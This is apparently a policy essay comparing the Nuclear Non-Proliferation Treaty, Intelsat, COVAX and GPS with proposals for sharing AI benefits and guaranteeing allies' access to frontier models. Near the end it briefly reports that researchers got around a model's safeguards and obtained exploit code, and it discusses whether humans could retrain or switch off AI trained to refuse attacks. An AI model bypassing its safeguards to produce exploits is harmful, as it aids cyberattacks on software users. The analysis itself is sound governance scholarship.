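| VI | Everyone | To negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming |

The duties are uneven. IAEA inspectors check that the non-nuclear members keep their promise, but nobody checks whether the nuclear states are negotiating disarmament in good faith, and Article VI has no deadline. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Amendments need the votes of all five, so the other members cannot change the terms by themselves, though they can leave on three months' notice.

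One of the benefits promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty turned out to be worthless. Article V promised non-nuclear members cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful jobs such as digging canals. Worries about fallout and weapons testing ended the idea, and no member ever received one.

### Why most states signed

Hunt's history of the treaty, *The Nuclear Club*, points out that most of the 124 countries then in the UN had little prospect of ever making a bomb. Many had stronger neighbours that might make one, and wanted the superpowers to hold those neighbours back. They also hoped nuclear energy would speed up their development.

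Other governments needed more persuasion to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea ratified it in 1975 after the United States threatened to cancel economic and nuclear contracts. Japan waited until 1976, after the United States had reaffirmed that it would defend the country. Indonesia showed little interest until it wanted reactors, and in 1978 a minister told parliament that joining would make nuclear aid possible.

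Scholars have described the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty both as a grand bargain that most members wanted and as a cartel of nuclear powers keeping everyone else out. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines these views in a game-theoretic model. Coercing a determined state takes so many resources that the superpowers can do it only if most states comply willingly. Most states comply because they expect the superpowers to stop the few that won't. The superpowers also have to collude, because otherwise one could restrain its allies while the other let its own allies arm.

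Suppose that stopping the spread of weapons is worth 20 to the superpowers together, and that coercing each unwilling state costs 1. If 30 states are unwilling, coercing them all costs 30, which is more than the superpowers would gain. If a package of benefits costing 5 reduces the number of unwilling states to 10, the total cost falls to 15, and the treaty is worth enforcing.

Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers began to collude after each had trouble with a newly nuclear ally, the United States with France and the Soviet Union with China. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this in a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He gives more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany and to each superpower's ability, by the 1960s, to devastate the other. If Nuti is right, rivals cooperate on restraint once they are about equally vulnerable. The United States and China might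 reach that point in AI, but a dominant state and its followers would not.

### The record

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Hunt counts a net increase of only four since 1968, because South Africa, Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine gave theirs up. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of the more than 180 states that joined it without nuclear weapons, only North Korea, which left in 2003, has since tested one.

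This somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because the states that most wanted nuclear weapons could stay out. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, but earlier studies did not find such an effect.

The technical help has been real but small. The IAEA assists about 150 countries with projects such as radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control. Its main fund for this work aims to raise just over €90 million a year, or about €600,000 per country. Pakistan receives help without having signed the treaty, so the money is not strictly a reward for restraint. Only about 30 countries generate nuclear power, and few of them are poor. After India's test, exporters agreed to limit sales of the most sensitive equipment. Many developing countries regard these limits as a breach of Article IV.

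Disarmament began only after the world's stockpile had grown from roughly 39,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. The stockpile is now about 12,000, including retired warheads. Most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, so the non-nuclear states can claim little credit for it. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026.

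Members review the treaty about every five years. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed outcome. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving future reviews.

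By then the draft had lost much of its content on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators had removed or weakened, including calls for a successor to New START, criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean states can keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments, even while the United States and China traded accusations about their arsenals. This fits the cartel account much better than the grand bargain account.

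### Four versions for AI

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is the closest AI counterpart to the nuclear bargain. Five years earlier, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research centre GovAI, compares ways to share AI's benefits without settling on one treaty. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 prioritises restraint and would bind the leading states too.

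| Proposal | Who gives up what | Who receives what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Members regulate dangerous frontier AI, and the states that gain most pay for benefits | Members, especially in the Global South, get cheaper models, compute, training or cash | A central body, fellow members, and powerful states' intelligence services |
| Windfall clause | Companies give up part of very large profits | People around the world get money or services | Not settled |
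| GovAI's options | Leading states or companies share resources, access or income | Mainly low- and middle-income countries | Depends on the option |
| MIRI's draft | Everyone, including the leaders, gives up large training runs and some research | Protection from superintelligence, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Inspectors and intelligence agencies, with the US and China also checking for themselves |

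O'Keefe's Chips for Peace relies on the United States and its allies contributing more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A state that broke the safety rules could lose access to chips and frontier models. O'Keefe accepts that many people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes fell short, and wants recipients themselves to work out which benefits would make the deal attractive. Benefits can also be too generous, because a country that received chips and model weights could leave the agreement and keep them.

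The windfall clause would work like an income tax, with rates that rise as a company's profits grow relative to the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or about $488 billion in all. That is $49 each for ten billion people. If it all went to the poorest tenth, each person would get almost half the yearly income of someone living on $3 a day.

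Recipients would not have to promise anything, so the clause would not secure their restraint. Companies might use accounting to avoid paying, or refuse outright. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that a company's obligation could shrink if its taxes and donations together became too high, so a US tax increase could divert money that would otherwise have gone abroad.

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three kinds: resources such as chips and data, access to finished AI systems, and money. Resources would give a recipient country the most independence, but are the easiest to use dangerously. Access is safer for the leading state because that state can withdraw it, but a recipient might not want to depend on it for the same reason. They warn that powerful states could use benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests.

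MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and the United States would give up its lead. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

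### What a poor state gives up

Leicht's joint frontier model would cost $125 billion a year, roughly Kenya's annual economic output. A country poorer than Kenya that promises not to build such a model gives up a right it could not use. In return, it might get affordable AI tutors and diagnostic tools, and stronger neighbours would accept the same limits on military AI. A serious accident with frontier AI could also hurt its people, even if they had little to do with building it.

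A poor country that refuses restraint could lose access to AI that it can buy today. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a scheme that would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Under such a scheme, signing looks sensible even if the benefits are modest.

The shared benefits may well be modest, because the leading state has little reason to give much in return for a promise when the other side gives up almost nothing by making it. The IAEA's €600,000 per country is consistent with that. A poor state can offer mostly its cooperation. It can refuse to host secret data centres or to let smugglers move chips through its ports, and its signature makes the rules look less like an arrangement among rich countries.

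AI dominance would further reduce what the leader would be willing to offer for compliance. In the earlier example, the superpowers spent 5 on benefits and saved the 20 they would have spent coercing 20 unwilling states. If AI let the leader coerce each state for 0.2 instead of 1, the same benefits would save only 4, which is less than the 5 spent on them, so the leader would do better to offer none. This would be true even if other states trusted the leader to keep its promises.

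*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from transformative technologies, whatever they can offer in return. Its reasons include human rights and the fact that knowledge is a collective product of humanity. If that is right, making access conditional on restraint requires poor countries to give something up for what they are already owed. But if the leader ignores that entitlement, a poor state might still reasonably accept the conditional offer.

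### The charge of permanent inequality

Some governments saw the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way to keep them subordinate. In 1967 India's negotiator V. C. Trivedi said his country could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid" but not an "atomic apartheid" in economic development. India never signed. Hunt also quotes the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai accusing the treaty's sponsors of "a new type of colonialism", although China joined in 1992.

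Trivedi's distinction is hard to apply to AI. A country without nuclear weapons can still become rich, as Japan and Germany did. But a country barred from frontier AI might lose the main source of growth in the coming decades, because the same system that could design a weapon may also run factories and discover drugs. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) stresses that benefit-sharing takes place within existing imbalances of power.

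It is also risky to assume that a country that cannot build frontier AI now never will. South Korea's income per head was about $200 a year when the NPT opened for signature. A treaty permanently barring poor countries from making advanced chips would have seemed harmless to it then, but today South Korea makes much of the memory in the world's AI processors.

MIRI's draft answers part of this charge because it would stop the leaders too. But people could still use existing AI, so companies that already had strong models would be in much the same position as the five states that tested a nuclear bomb before 1967. The draft would also restrict surprisingly small owners of computing hardware. A university with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

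A time limit would help more than a general promise of equality. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and lost the chance to make renewal depend on disarmament. An AI treaty that expired every five years unless most of the recipients voted to renew it would give them regular chances to set conditions for renewal. The leading states would probably resist this because it would also make the restraint less certain.

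### Uranium and AI

An AI model's benefits and dangers are much harder to separate than those of nuclear technology, where a country can receive reactor fuel without receiving a bomb. A model that is good enough at biology to help design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen. The leading state can keep such a model on its own computers and screen foreign users' requests, but then it can also cut off their access. If it hands the model over, it loses control of both uses. O'Keefe regards this as a central problem in designing an agreement, since the benefits have to strengthen the recipients without allowing them to break the agreement and keep what they were given.

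Private companies want to sell AI, and the best-known chatbots are already available in most countries. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that benefit sharing may be redundant if the market spreads AI anyway. A government should therefore ask what a treaty would give it that it could not buy, because a discount on a service already on sale would be poor compensation for a permanent restriction.

Private ownership also complicates the leading state's side of the bargain. Governments built and controlled the first nuclear bombs, but companies hold most AI compute and the best models. A state that promised to share these would have to pay or compel the companies. O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace works best when private firms develop frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith, but worries that governments would regulate their own national champions or military projects too leniently.

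Some benefits avoid most of these problems. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with basic digital infrastructure and with AI applications for health, education and other development goals. These carry little risk of spreading dangerous capabilities. Leading states could pay for them without a treaty, but recipients would then have no legal claim if the money stopped.

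## Whether a dominant state would keep a promise to share

A legal claim to shared benefits is useful only if the dominant state honours the claim once it no longer needs the claimants. No court could force that state to comply. Other states cannot force the nuclear powers to comply with the disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, and those powers have been slow to act on it. Other countries would have to work out whether sharing would still be in the dominant state's interest.

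### When it pays to keep the promise

Suppose the leader gives other countries money or AI services worth *s* a year and gains *c* a year from their cooperation, which might include supplying chips, hosting military bases or holding back from building frontier AI. If the leader withholds *s*, it still gains *c* that year, but the others then stop cooperating for good. The leader values a gain next year at *d* times the same gain today, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

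A leader gets *c* once if it defaults, or *c* − *s* every year if it always pays. The yearly amounts are worth (*c* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *d*) today. Paying is at least as good as defaulting if that total is at least *c*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d* × *c*.

With *d* at 0.9, a promise to pay 5 a year holds when cooperation is worth 10, because the limit is 9. It fails when cooperation is worth 4, because the limit is then 3.6. The leader is equally patient and owes the same amount in both cases, but it needs the others less in the second.

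A fall in *c* undermines cooperation before it happens if countries can foresee it. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 until year 5 and 4 from year 6 onwards. In year 5 the leader would have to give up 5 to preserve cooperation worth only 3.6 to it, so it would stop sharing a year early. The other countries can work this out too, so they would refuse to cooperate in year 5. The leader would then have no reason to share in year 4, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

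In reality, nobody knows when the leader would become dominant. If there is a 20% chance each year that this happens and *c* drops to zero, the limit in the first example falls from 9 to 7.2, so the leader would still keep its promise to pay 5. But the promise has only about an 11% chance of lasting ten years, because the leader would stop paying once it became dominant, which is when recipients would most need the payments.

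This is why countries hesitate to give up leverage at the start. Suppose a country has a fall-back worth 2 a year, or 20 in total at the same discount rate, and the leader offers it 5 a year to give up that fall-back. Three years of payments are worth only 13.6. The country would have to expect at least five years of payments before accepting.

Doubt about whether a dominant state would share can lead to conflict. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a state that is weak now but growing, and that has to buy off a stronger state partly with later payments. The most it can credibly promise is whatever it could not later secure for itself by fighting. If AI made the leader certain to win a war that destroyed 10% of what was at stake, the leader could secure 90% by force, so it could credibly promise the others only 10%. That share would shrink as AI made coercion less destructive.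 States that could get more by acting early would have reason to do so. Middle powers would be very unlikely to go to war with the United States, but they might withhold chips while that could still hurt it, and China could do much more.

### Wealth, law and reputation

Optimists can reply that sharing would cost a very rich leader almost nothing. In Davidson's extreme case, where the United States produces 99% of world output, giving away 1% of American output would roughly double everyone else's income. If the leader also valued generosity for its own sake at *b* a year, it would keep paying as long as *s* ≤ *b* + *d* × *c*. Under complete dominance *c* might be zero, and the leader would then keep paying only if *s* ≤ *b*.

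The history of foreign aid suggests that *b* is small. Rich donor countries gave about 0.33% of their income in 1992 and 0.22% in 1997, although they had become richer and aid was already cheap for them. The Cold War had just ended, which removed one of the main reasons for giving. Wiaterek and Snoeij think AI benefit sharing works in much the same way, as a form of soft-power rivalry in which fairness barely affects decisions. A leader without a rival would have less reason to share. The expense may also matter less to the leader than the risk that transferring advanced AI can strengthen a country that might later refuse its requests.

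Domestic law is only a modest obstacle to breaking a promise to share. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. AI companies have more reason to resist, because they would lose customers. But CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has begun deciding who gets the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Washington eased its June order after two weeks for some "trusted" US firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). American companies may therefore fight hard only for their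 own access.

A reputation for breaking promises could also hurt the leader's trade, borrowing or military cooperation. In the example where the promise fails, with *c* at 4, the leader would keep it if breaking it also meant losing at least 1.6 a year in these areas. A loss that large seems realistic for a state with only a commercial lead. The threat of such losses is much less effective under full dominance, because a state that no longer needs chips from its allies may not need their loans or bases either.

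### Devices that could bind a leader

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not limit its own future power, which states sometimes do by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes. A state leading in AI could try this while it still wanted something from others. The ways of doing so differ in who could undo them and how soon.

| Device | How it would work | Who could undo it | When |
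|---|---|---|---|
| Equity stakes | Other countries own part of the AI companies | The leader's government, by taxing, freezing or seizing shares | At any time |
| Compute on the recipient's soil | The host can seize the computers | The company, by locking or deleting its model; the leader's government, by stopping new chips | The model at once, the chips over a few years |
| Shared governance | Partners can block important decisions | The leader, by leaving or building a rival system | After a notice period, or once the rival works |
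| Held-back supplies | Partners sell chips and machines gradually | The leader's industry, by making substitutes | Roughly two to ten years, depending on the product |
| Right to disable data centres | Partners can shut down or destroy the leader's compute | The leader's engineers or armed forces, by removing the switches or building secret sites | As soon as they can do it undetected |
| Models trained to refuse | AI will not help attack other states | Anyone able to retrain, replace or switch off the models | Until people lose that ability |

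*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft commitment devices, which penalize breaking a commitment, from hard ones, which make breaking it impossible. Most commitment devices are soft.

Equity has the advantage that the leader would have to act to default, whereas it could default on promised payments by simply not making them. If foreigners owned 20% of the AI companies and the United States taxed away half the profits, the foreigners would be left with 10%, but American shareholders would also lose half of theirs. Washington could avoid that by freezing only foreign holdings, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a proposal for wide international shareholding, acknowledges that a US-based company would remain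 under US law, so Washington could still stop it from deploying its products.

A country that hosts American data centres could threaten to seize them if the United States broke its promise to share, but this would give it little leverage because most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. The American model on a seized data centre might also be wiped. The host would still have the processors and could run an open-weight model on them, so hosting is more useful as a fallback than as a threat.

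Held-back supplies work better because they act directly on *c*. If a country delivers lithography machines year by year instead of selling ten years' worth in advance, it can withhold the rest, which gives the leader a reason to keep paying until it can make its own. A country can also ask for technology instead of money. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The laggard keeps up well enough to resume racing if the leader reneges, so the pact can work where a promise of cash would not be believable. But when the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather race, and a leader far ahead, as a dominant AI state would be almost by definition, has little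 to fear from a laggard that races.

Davidson's plan for Forethought includes two stronger safeguards. The first, which Davidson credits to the AI Futures Project, would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access to AI. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. Allies could demand this in exchange for continuing to supply chips, before the United States was strong enough to do without them.

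The threat would be more believable against a complete cut-off than against a small breach, because carrying it out would also destroy the service the allies wanted back. The switches could also make a crisis more dangerous. If American engineers could secretly disable them, both sides would be tempted to move first, the allies by using the switches and the Americans by disabling them. Powell shows that large advantages from moving first can lead to war, because a state that waits gives the advantage to its opponent. A hostile government or a hacker might also gain control of the switches.

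Davidson's other proposal is that the United States train superintelligence itself to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Americans could still become vastly richer than everyone else and, on the optimistic view, would lose only the option of conquest, which they don't much want. In return, allies would cooperate economically and leave the data centres alone. In a more ambitious version, the United States would also train the AI to give other countries equal access to frontier models, protecting their incomes as well as their independence.

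Davidson also sets out the pessimistic case, which looks stronger. The United States would be fully bound only if it could not retrain the AI, switch it off, build a more powerful replacement, change the law or bomb the computers it runs on. Americans would have to hand political and military power to AI permanently. Other countries would need to check the model's training and also know whether people and other AI systems could together overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. A refusal by the AI would therefore be a firm guarantee only if Americans could not reverse it, and that would mean giving up human control of AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents might serve as commitment devices, but also warns that the ability to make credible commitments can create new risks.

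Davidson expects any such handover to be gradual, with no clear point at which people would lose the ability to take back control. Smaller steps would be easier to agree on. Allies could ask to see the published rules for the AI models the US government uses and press for military AI that obeys international law, but they would have to do so while they still had leverage.

### Intelsat, COVAX and GPS

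Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, is the closest precedent for shared governance. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. It chose to share it, mostly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. But under the treaty, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), important decisions also needed 12.5 percentage points of votes from other members, or 8.5 points for some decisions after 60 days without agreement. The treaty also committed the United States to call a conference on permanent rules.

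The United States kept that commitment even though doing so reduced its control. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and ended an American company's management of the system. *The New Cable-TV Act* reports that the American share was 24% by about 1984. Forethought explains, however, that everyone in 1964 expected the American technological lead to shrink. The United States was promising to give up power it expected to lose. An AI leader that expected its lead to grow would be giving up much more by keeping the same promise.

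The United States had also reserved the right, in its Communications Satellite Act of 1962, to set up separate satellite systems when its national interest required it. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit* (Schwartz, 1986) recounts that Europeans wanted all members to have this right. The United States objected, but used the right itself twenty years later, when *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* (Reagan, 1984) declared that separate systems were "required in the national interest". This was a partial withdrawal, because the United States still consulted Intelsat and kept the new systems off the public telephone network.

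Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. Competition had forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination gave poor countries the same cuts. Rich members no longer wanted to support those lower prices for poor countries. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the American motive for sharing. In the model's terms, *c* had fallen. Although the promise did not last, developing countries got more than thirty years of service from the arrangement.

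COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until mid-January 2022. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply for themselves. COVAX also relied on a large Indian manufacturer, and India restricted vaccine exports in March 2021 to deal with its own outbreak. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses by the time it closed in December 2023, but by then many people no longer wanted them.

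No dominant state broke a promise in the COVAX case, so it provides little evidence about a leader that has stopped needing others. It does show that an emergency can lower *d*, because a government facing thousands of deaths a day gives little weight to next year. If *d* fell to 0.4, the limit on payments would be only 4 even with cooperation worth 10, and the promise to pay 5 would fail. A shortage of chips during a war or a wave of cyberattacks might have the same effect on a promise to share AI.

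GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is the most encouraging case. In September 1983, two weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, the Reagan administration promised to make GPS available to civilians for free. The United States has kept that promise for more than forty years. At first it deliberately limited the civilian signal's accuracy to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000, when the United States had no rival superpower, and accuracy improved about tenfold. In 2007 the United States made the commitment more binding by announcing that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the signal in this way.

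The promise to share GPS is unusually easy to keep. An extra user costs nothing, so *s* is close to zero and even a small *c* is enough. American drivers and airlines also use the civilian signal, so degrading it worldwide would hurt them too, although the US military can still jam it in a particular region. Still, Europe and China trusted the promise so little that they each spent billions on their own navigation systems. An AI company, by contrast, has to pay for the computing behind every answer, and it can cut off one country without affecting anyone else.

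### Signs of a credible promise

Friendly speeches are poor evidence, because a leader that meant to break its promise would give them too. The leader's purchases are better evidence. If it is paying to replace foreign lithography machines and chips with its own, *c* is falling. If it keeps buying them abroad when it could make them at home, it gives others a reason to trust it.

A shortage of computing power would test the promise better than years of plenty. If the United States ran short for several months and still served foreign hospitals and ministries on the same terms as American ones, recipients would have more reason to trust it. They would learn almost as much if the arrangement survived a new president who had campaigned against it, or if an American court ordered the government to restore a foreign customer's access and the government obeyed.

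Partners can also test the devices. They can ask inspectors to check that a data centre's kill switch works, or run a hosted model for a week with its connection to the United States cut. Devices that pass may fail after an upgrade, so partners would have to repeat the tests. If the leader began refusing them, that would be a useful warning.

The order of exchange also matters. In the earlier example, three years of payments fell about 6.5 short of what the country's fall-back was worth. The leader could pay that difference before the country gave anything up. The leader might fear that the country would take the money and keep the fall-back, so the two sides could trade in small steps, with a limited concession after each delivery of AI or computing power. A leader that wanted all the concessions first, and offered only promises in return, would not address the main reason to doubt that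 it would share.

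## Whether allies can rely on the leader's protection and access

Since 1949 the United States has promised to defend its European allies, although keeping that promise could mean losing American cities in a nuclear war. An ally that depended on American AI for its security would need two further promises: that Washington would help if someone attacked the ally with AI, and that the models it used for defense would keep running. The nuclear promise has a long record, but the AI promises had their first serious test only in June 2026, when allies lost access to two American models for at least nineteen days.

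### Why a nuclear guarantee is hard to believe

Extended deterrence is a state's threat to use force, including nuclear weapons, to protect an ally. People are more likely to doubt that a country would fight for an ally's survival than for its own. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a president who retaliated for an attack on an ally would have risked losing one of those cities. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

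Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attacker. Suppose nuclear retaliation would harm the attacker 20 times as much as conquering an ally would benefit it. A 5% chance of retaliation would then cancel the expected gain. The ally wants retaliation to be much more certain, because it would be occupied or destroyed if the threat failed. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that 5% credibility would deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took 95%.

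In a 1984 article on alliance politics, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears behind this problem. Abandonment is the fear that an ally will not help when it should. Entrapment is the fear that an ally will drag its partner into a war over something the partner doesn't care about. Easing one fear tends to make the other worse. In the late 1970s, for example, West European leaders worried that the United States would not risk its cities for theirs, and NATO agreed to station new American missiles in Europe. By 1983 hundreds of thousands of Europeans were protesting that the missiles could turn their countries into a battlefield.

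### How well the Cold War remedies worked

The United States kept roughly 300,000 troops in Western Europe for much of the Cold War, but its garrison in West Berlin was far too small to hold the city. The strategist Thomas Schelling explained what those soldiers could do: "Bluntly, they can die." After their deaths, a president could hardly stay out of the war. The Soviet Union never attacked West Berlin, though it may never have wanted to badly enough. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that such small forces are a poor deterrent, because an attacker can hope to win before help arrives, and a few deaths need not push a president into a larger war.

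Washington also stationed nuclear weapons in Europe, about 7,000 of them by the early 1970s. Under an arrangement called nuclear sharing, allied pilots would drop some of the bombs in a war. Americans kept custody of these bombs and controlled their release, so an ally could refuse to take part but could not use them on its own.

NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, set up in 1966, gave allies information and a role in writing the guidelines for nuclear use. It helped settle a long dispute over whether West Germany should have some control over nuclear weapons. The final decision stayed with the American president, who had promised to consult allies only if time and circumstances allowed.

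Britain and France reduced their dependence most, by building their own bombs. Britain's experience most resembles an ally losing access to AI. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. Congress ended most of that cooperation with the McMahon Act in 1946, when many members did not know about the agreement. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the United States restored cooperation in 1958.

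The United States shocked Britain again in 1962 by cancelling Skybolt, a missile Britain was counting on for its bomber force. It did so because of cost and failed tests, not a quarrel with Britain. Within weeks Kennedy offered Polaris submarine missiles instead. Britain got a better weapon but relied even more on American suppliers.

South Korea has tried consultation more recently. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised to make every effort to consult Seoul before using nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. The two governments set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons. That July an American ballistic missile submarine visited Busan, the first such visit in four decades.

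The declaration does not seem to have reassured the South Korean public much. In Gallup Korea polls for the Chey Institute, support for a South Korean nuclear bomb fell only from 76.6% shortly before the declaration to 72.8% about a year later. The share who expected the United States to use its nuclear deterrent in a crisis on the peninsula fell from 51% to 39%. In a 2025 Asan Institute poll, about three-quarters again favoured a bomb. North Korea's growing arsenal may explain some of this, so the polls do not prove that consultation failed.

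In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser compared two of the remedies using data from 1950 to 2000. A public defence pact binds the protector because breaking it would damage the protector's reputation. Stationing nuclear weapons abroad is a sunk cost, which the protector pays in advance to show that it is serious. Fuhrmann and Sechser found that states with a formal defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to be attacked, but that nuclear weapons on their soil added no measurable protection.

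The second result may partly reflect where Washington sent the weapons. If they went to the allies in most danger, those allies might have been attacked more often without them. The estimated effect of treaties has the opposite bias, since a protector is more likely to sign one with a country it would defend anyway.

Allies should also distinguish between a promise that deters attackers and one that the protector would keep. Molly Berkemeier and Fuhrmann reported in 2018 that states honoured about half of the alliance commitments tested by war between 1816 and 2003, and only about 22% of those tested after 1945. But attackers tend to choose victims they expect to fight without allies, so these figures include few of the firmest commitments.

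### What an AI guarantee would cover

Protection from AI-enabled attack is the closest equivalent to the nuclear umbrella. If a hostile state used AI to shut down an ally's power grid, the leader would retaliate or threaten to. NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause. But victims often cannot tell quickly who attacked them, and most cyberattacks do too little damage to justify a war.

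If AI dominance let the leader stop missiles and secure its own networks, it would risk little by defending an ally, so its threats would be more believable than American nuclear threats were in the 1960s. But it would also need allies less, so it would be more likely to abandon them. And it could provoke enemies at little risk to itself, even when they could still hurt its less protected allies.

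Allies also need access to defensive models, because retaliation does little to stop criminals and a hospital or bank has to find the flaws in its own software before attackers do. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published nine days before the June order, warned that alignment with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

Allies may also want a say in how the leader uses its models. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use the Mythos model in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If an adversary retaliated against Estonia or Poland instead of the United States, those countries would suffer for a decision they had no part in. Snyder calls this risk entrapment. The closest Cold War remedy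 is NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies consult on nuclear policy.

The leader has to act on a nuclear guarantee only in a crisis, but it has to supply AI access every day. Healey's 5% chance of retaliation might deter an invasion, but a model that worked 5% of the time would be almost useless to a hospital. Even if the chance of a cut-off on any given day were only one in a thousand, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 31%.

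Daily supply lets allies find out early, and without losing much, whether the supplier is reliable. West Germany could only have found out in a war whether its nuclear guarantee would be honored.

### The order of 12 June

At the start of June, allies were gaining access to Anthropic's Mythos. In April Anthropic had given about 50 organisations an early version to find flaws in important software, and they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The countries include France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times list quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body to join.

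On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5, for selected organisations, had fewer. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

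The trouble started when Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

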